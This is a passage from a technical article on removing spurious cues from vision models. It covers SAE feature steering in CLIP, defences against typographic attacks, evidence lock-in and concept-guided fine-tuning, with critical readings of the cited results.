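*Inside the Visual Mind* demonstrates steering on the misclassified waterbird discussed earlier, changing only the "tree" and "rock" features. The last column of the table converts the model's confidence $p$ in "landbird" into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are positive when the model favours "landbird".

| Edit | "tree" | "rock" | Prediction | Log-odds of "landbird" |
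|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.46 | Landbird, 54% | 0.16 |
| Land features set to zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | Waterbird, 89% | −2.09 |
| Land features raised | 5.00 | 5.00 | Landbird, 94% | 2.75 |

Removing about five units of activation lowered the log-odds by 2.25, and adding about five units raised them by 2.59. The two features therefore affect this prediction in the expected direction, and by similar amounts whether activation is removed or added.

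The new answer doesn't show that the model recognises the bird, because the "water" feature is still active at 3.90 and may be the reason for the change. The same edit could also cause errors on other pictures. Suppose the model correctly labels a landbird in a forest with 85% confidence, and its "tree" and "rock" features are as strong and have the same effect as in the first picture. Removing them would lower its confidence in "landbird" to 37%, making its answer wrong. One picture isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

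### How many features can steer CLIP?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can change the output in a specific way. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. To test a feature, they set it to the same strength on every patch and measured how CLIP's match with each of 5,000 words changed. If $P_{i,v}$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the edit and $\tilde P_{i,v}$ is the probability afterwards, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

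$$S_f = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\tilde P_{i,v} - P_{i,v}\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of images. A feature that moves almost all the probability to one word scores about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, it scores about 0.1, which is the threshold that Joseph and colleagues used. At the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested exceeded it, or 11%. About 100 moved all the probability to a single word. One of these responded to dragons, while a feature called "apache" spread its effect over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

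The share of neurons that were steerable was similar to the share of SAE features, but an SAE has many more features than a layer has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons to about 50. The SAE's advantage here comes from its size, since only 192 neurons were tested and each gave access to more words on average than a feature did.

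The test also used an extreme strength of 150, beyond which the output no longer changed. A feature that controls the output at this strength may have little influence at its normal strength. A low score can also be misleading, because the vocabulary may lack the right word. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" rather than a single word, but it could still be important as a background cue. Kulkarni and colleagues cite research on language models in which features with a clear meaning failed to control the concept they responded to, so researchers have to test steering separately from interpretability.

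### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and text

To find the features for a known cue, Joseph and colleagues divide the training images into those with the cue and those without it. They then select every feature $j$ whose average activation is higher by more than a threshold $\tau$ when the cue is present:

$$S = \big\{\, j : \bar f_j^{\text{ cue}} > \bar f_j^{\text{ no cue}} + \tau \,\big\}$$

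They set these features to zero in one layer at a time. In the strict version, they choose $\tau$ on validation images to get the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version prioritises the worst group and lets accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. On CelebA, the task was to recognise gender, with blond hair as the cue, the reverse of Sagawa and colleagues' task. The table shows the best layers, numbered from 0.

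| Dataset | Edit | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | – | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| CelebA | Strict | 7 and 8 | 93.3–93.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 9 | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | None | – | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 2 | 69.0% | 24.6% |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 5 | 70.1% | 36.6% |

The strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages match a worst group of 180 images, so the edit corrected about six of them. On Waterbirds, the worst group apparently has 642 images, and the edit corrected 14. These are the best results from many combinations of layers and SAEs, so some of the gain may be luck. The relaxed gains of about 16 and 91 images are more convincing, because removing random features barely changed worst-group accuracy.

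Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are better edited in early layers, before the model mixes them with other information, and that localised cues such as hair are better edited in later layers. Two datasets are too few to confirm this.

On Waterbirds, the selection rule can't separate water features from waterbird features. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 on every water background and another at strength 1 on every waterbird. In the training set, the "water" feature's average activation is higher by 1 on images with water than on images with land. But waterbirds appear in 85% of the water images and under 2% of the land images, so the "waterbird" feature's average is also higher, by about 0.84. Most thresholds that select the "water" feature therefore also select the "waterbird" feature, and removing both deletes the evidence that the model should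 use.

Typographic attacks avoid this problem. In these attacks, someone writes a word like "tiger" on a picture of something else, and CLIP classifies the picture according to the word. Joseph and colleagues added text to each of their images, so the sets with and without text differed only in the text. They selected the features that responded to the text, along with any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary.

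They tested the edit on three collections of attacked pictures (RTA-100, PAINT and one by Materzyńska and colleagues) and compared it with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to the class names.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE edit | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

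The SAE edit alone did about as well as Defense-Prefix on two of the collections and worse on the third, where combining the two methods gave the best result. The edit lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Suppressing text worked much better than suppressing backgrounds, possibly because the matched pictures made the right features easier to find.

### How do the Waterbirds results compare?

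Chen and colleagues edited the same CLIP model but classified birds with a linear probe. They chose features automatically, by extracting one concept circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits help to recognise the bird and that features in only one represent the background. They then set the background features to their average values.

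The main comparison was with SpLiCE, which describes an image's CLIP vector with a few words. A person removes the background by deleting words such as "bamboo" and "forest" from this description. The edit is easy to understand, but it works only on the last layer's output, where CLIP compares images with words.

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
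| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues describe the CLT's gains as 23% over the original model and 11.0% over SpLiCE. Both figures are percentage points.

*Inside the Visual Mind* claims that editing concepts with ViSAE improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2% and outperforms existing methods by 23.8%. The abstract gives no starting accuracy, so these could be percentage points or relative gains. The two papers share several researchers, and both report edits to a CLIP ViT. If ViSAE also started from a worst-group accuracy of 0.48, the two readings would imply the following.

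| Reading | ViSAE's accuracy | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.48 + 0.482 ≈ 0.96 | 0.96 − 0.238 ≈ 0.72 |
| Relative gains | 0.48 × 1.482 ≈ 0.71 | 0.48 × (1 + 0.482 − 0.238) ≈ 0.60 |

The second row fits the other paper much better, because SpLiCE scored exactly 0.60 there and no earlier method in that comparison reached 0.72. The gain is therefore more likely to be relative, which would mean worst-group accuracy rose by about 23 points rather than 48. This isn't certain, because the starting accuracy is an assumption and Chen and colleagues use "%" for percentage points.

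Several differences could explain why the results vary so much between studies:

- **The classifier.** Joseph and colleagues appear to have classified birds by comparing images with class names, which gave a worst-group accuracy of only 22.4% before any edit. CLIP may not understand "landbird" very well, and removing the background can't fix that. A probe learns the two classes from labelled images.
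- **The choice of features.** With SpLiCE, a person chose the words, and the ViSAE example similarly edits features named after land concepts. The other two studies used automatic rules. If Chen and colleagues' training images kept the usual proportions, their rule could also mistake features for bird type for background features.
- **The layers.** Joseph and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and SpLiCE changes only the output. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, so removing it affects all of them.

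None of these explains why an SAE reached only 0.53 in Chen and colleagues' comparison while the CLT reached 0.71, because both used the same selection method, dictionary size and sparsity. Chen and colleagues argue that SAE circuits are less faithful, but SAEs might do better with the gradient correction used in the residual replacement model. If ViSAE really reached 0.71 from the same starting point, an SAE with well-chosen features can do as well as a CLT.

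### Could a general shift explain the gain?

Both groups in Chen and colleagues' table are on land, so an edit could score well on them by making the model answer "waterbird" more often on every background, without reducing its dependence on the background. In a made-up example where a positive score means "waterbird", a waterbird contributes +1, a landbird −1, a water background +0.8 and a land background −1.2.

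| Group | Original score | Background removed | Every score raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.2 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Landbird on land | −2.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Landbird on water | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.3 (wrong) |

Both edits fix the model's mistake on the waterbird on land, and the model still classifies the landbird on land correctly. Only the last row shows that the second edit introduces a mistake in another group.

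By a rough estimate from the published figures, a shift could explain most of the gain in accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.71. The estimate assumes that the probe's scores for the two kinds of bird on land follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the cut-off for "waterbird" until accuracy on landbirds fell from 0.98 to 0.95 would then raise accuracy on waterbirds to about 0.64, or anywhere between 0.58 and 0.70 given the rounding in the table.

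Chen and colleagues removed features from both the water and land circuits, so their method isn't designed to favour "waterbird". But removing features can still make the model favour one answer. When they removed random active features, accuracy rose to 1.00 on landbirds and fell to 0.22 on waterbirds, so the model became more likely to answer "landbird".

On the standard test set, the CLT's edit would lead the model to classify about 148 more waterbirds on land correctly and about 68 fewer landbirds on land, for a net gain of 80 images. Chen and colleagues reported only these two groups, following SpLiCE's evaluation. The test set also has 2,255 landbirds on water, and a drop in accuracy of 3.6 percentage points in that group would cancel the gain. Reporting all four groups would show whether the edit made the model less dependent on the background.

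*No Training Wheels* (2025) describes a method that carries a similar risk but doesn't use an SAE. It compares the average activations of majority and minority groups within a class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and subtracts the difference, called a bias vector, from the residual stream. Comparing birds of the same type avoids confusing the bird with its background, and the paper reports better worst-group accuracy with little effect on other groups. But if the edit came just before a linear classifier, subtracting the bias vector would change every image's score by the same amount, as in the last column of the example. Setting an SAE feature to zero changes the scores only of images in which that feature is active.

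### Side effects and incomplete removal

An edit can fail by removing too much or too little. It is likely to remove too much when the feature represents more than the cue, as with a "blue" feature that responds to both lakes and feathers, or one of Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" features. Setting such a feature to zero may stop the model from recognising the object in some pictures.

Removing even a perfect "water" feature can harm a model's performance on other tasks. Losing the ability to recognise lakes may not matter in a bird classifier, but it would in a model that also describes scenes. The 0.7-point loss on ImageNet from suppressing text is an average over many classes, so the loss could be larger for the few that people recognise partly by their writing, such as book jackets.

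If the SAE has spread a cue over many features, editing is likely to remove too little of it. To deal with this, Joseph and colleagues add features with similar directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would hardly ever reach their similarity threshold of 0.2, so the added features probably have something in common with the originals, though not necessarily the same meaning. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the cue but also remove more unrelated information.

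After the edit, a researcher can train a new probe to check whether the cue is still detectable, then change the image's background to test whether the classifier uses what remains of the cue.

### Can a cue keep its influence after removal?

Timing can make removal fail even if the researcher knows exactly where the cue is. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pairs of pictures with and without a cue. For Waterbirds, the bird stayed the same and the background changed. They ran both pictures through the classifier. At one layer, they replaced the activations of the background patches in the first run with those from the second, then let the first run continue. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

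$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l^{\text{edited}}}{z(x) - z(x^{\text{no cue}})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, $z(x^{\text{no cue}})$ its score for the picture without the cue, and $z_l^{\text{edited}}$ its score after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the score is 10 with the original background and 6 without it. If replacing the patches at an early layer lowers the score to 6.4, then $W_l$ = 0.9 and the edit has removed 90% of the effect. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers it only to 9.6, $W_l$ = 0.1.

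Wang and Lu call the point after which $W_l$ stays low "evidence lock-in". They tested a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, using only pairs in which the cue clearly affected the score, and found lock-in in 93.1% of them, typically a little over halfway through the network. In 91.0% of cases, the best layer to edit came before lock-in. The best edit before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 8.6 points higher than the best edit after it.

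This is probably because attention has already carried information about the background to other tokens. Wang and Lu's method never replaces the CLS token, so the classifier can still use whatever that token has taken in. Their paper's title states that classifiers keep using cues after removal, but "removal" here means removal from the original patches partway through the network. If the cue is absent from the input image, the CLS token cannot pick it up.

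The finding doesn't apply directly to SAE edits, which can change a feature on every token, but Joseph and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. With their L1-trained SAEs and the relaxed rule, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.6% after an edit at layer 5, and 33.2%, 28.7%, 24.9% and 22.7% after edits at layers 6, 7, 8 and 9. The layer 9 edit had almost no effect. Many SAE studies use the second-to-last layer, which may be too late to remove a background feature from the patches. A late edit can still help if it changes the vector passed to the classifier, as SpLiCE does.

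Wang and Lu also developed a correction called Evidence Reset, which keeps the classifier fixed and trains one small network to choose a layer before lock-in and another to fill in the background patches as if the cue were absent. The table shows some of their Waterbirds results, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. GroupDRO is Sagawa and colleagues' training method, and DFR retrains only the last layer. The last column shows how far the predictions remain from those for pictures without the cue, so lower is better.

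| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0% | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| DFR | 96.1% | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 94.1% | 85.7% | 0.36 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 96.0% | 91.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 0.14 |

GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%, yet its predictions still depended considerably on the background. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a cue. The last column should be read with some caution, because it lists 0.89 for the uncorrected model, which should score 1 by Wang and Lu's definition.

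Evidence Reset also has an advantage over the retraining methods because it receives a mask marking the background in every test picture. Such a mask would be hard to provide for a cue that nobody has identified or that has no clear location, such as blur.

### Retraining the model instead

Steering leaves in place the weights that learned to use the cue. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, change the weights so that the model bases its predictions on named parts of the object. Their method (CFT) has three steps:

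1. Ask GPT-4o-mini for concepts that help to recognise each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark these concepts in the training pictures. Discard concepts that it rarely finds.
3. Fine-tune the ViT so that its heat maps highlight the marked regions and nothing else.

The heat maps come from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. If $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of patch $p$, between 0 and 1, and $M$ is the set of marked patches, the loss for the heat map is

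$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar M|} \sum_{p \in \bar M} \log (1 - \Phi_p)$$

where $\bar M$ contains all other patches. A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the second sum, while one with a relevance of 0.1 adds only 0.1. A further term rewards the model for keeping its own predictions, since training on heat maps alone caused a severe drop in accuracy.

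Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Choosing the concepts took more, at 30 images per class, but no part of the procedure required people to annotate images by hand. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three ViTs and one convolutional network. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ordinary classifiers mislabel, and ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles.

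| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| Art and cartoons | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| Sketches | +2.38 | +0.83 |

The gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were just as large for classes the model hadn't seen during fine-tuning, so it didn't simply memorise where to look for particular objects. The exact size of the gains is less certain, because the paper's tables give three different figures for ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning (24.1%, 26.1% and 27.8%).

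When Elisha and colleagues removed the term that penalises relevance outside the marked regions, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%. When they removed the term that rewards relevance inside those regions, accuracy stayed at 24.1%. So on this dataset, the benefit comes mostly from penalising relevance outside the marked regions. The choice of regions still matters, since marking the whole object instead of its named parts gave 24.1% in a comparison where CFT scored 26.1%.

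These results aren't directly comparable with the Waterbirds edits. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are difficult for many reasons besides backgrounds, so better accuracy is only indirect evidence that the model relies less on spurious cues. The heat maps also matched the objects better after fine-tuning, but the model had been trained to produce such maps. It might still use the background in ways the maps don't show, so changing the background in test images would be a better check.

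CFT doesn't require anyone to find the spurious cue first, whereas steering needs a list of features to edit. But CFT depends on the language model's judgement of what belongs to a class. Elisha and colleagues mention that water can support the recognition of a duck. If GPT-4o-mini put "water" on its list for ducks, CFT would train the model to rely on water even more.
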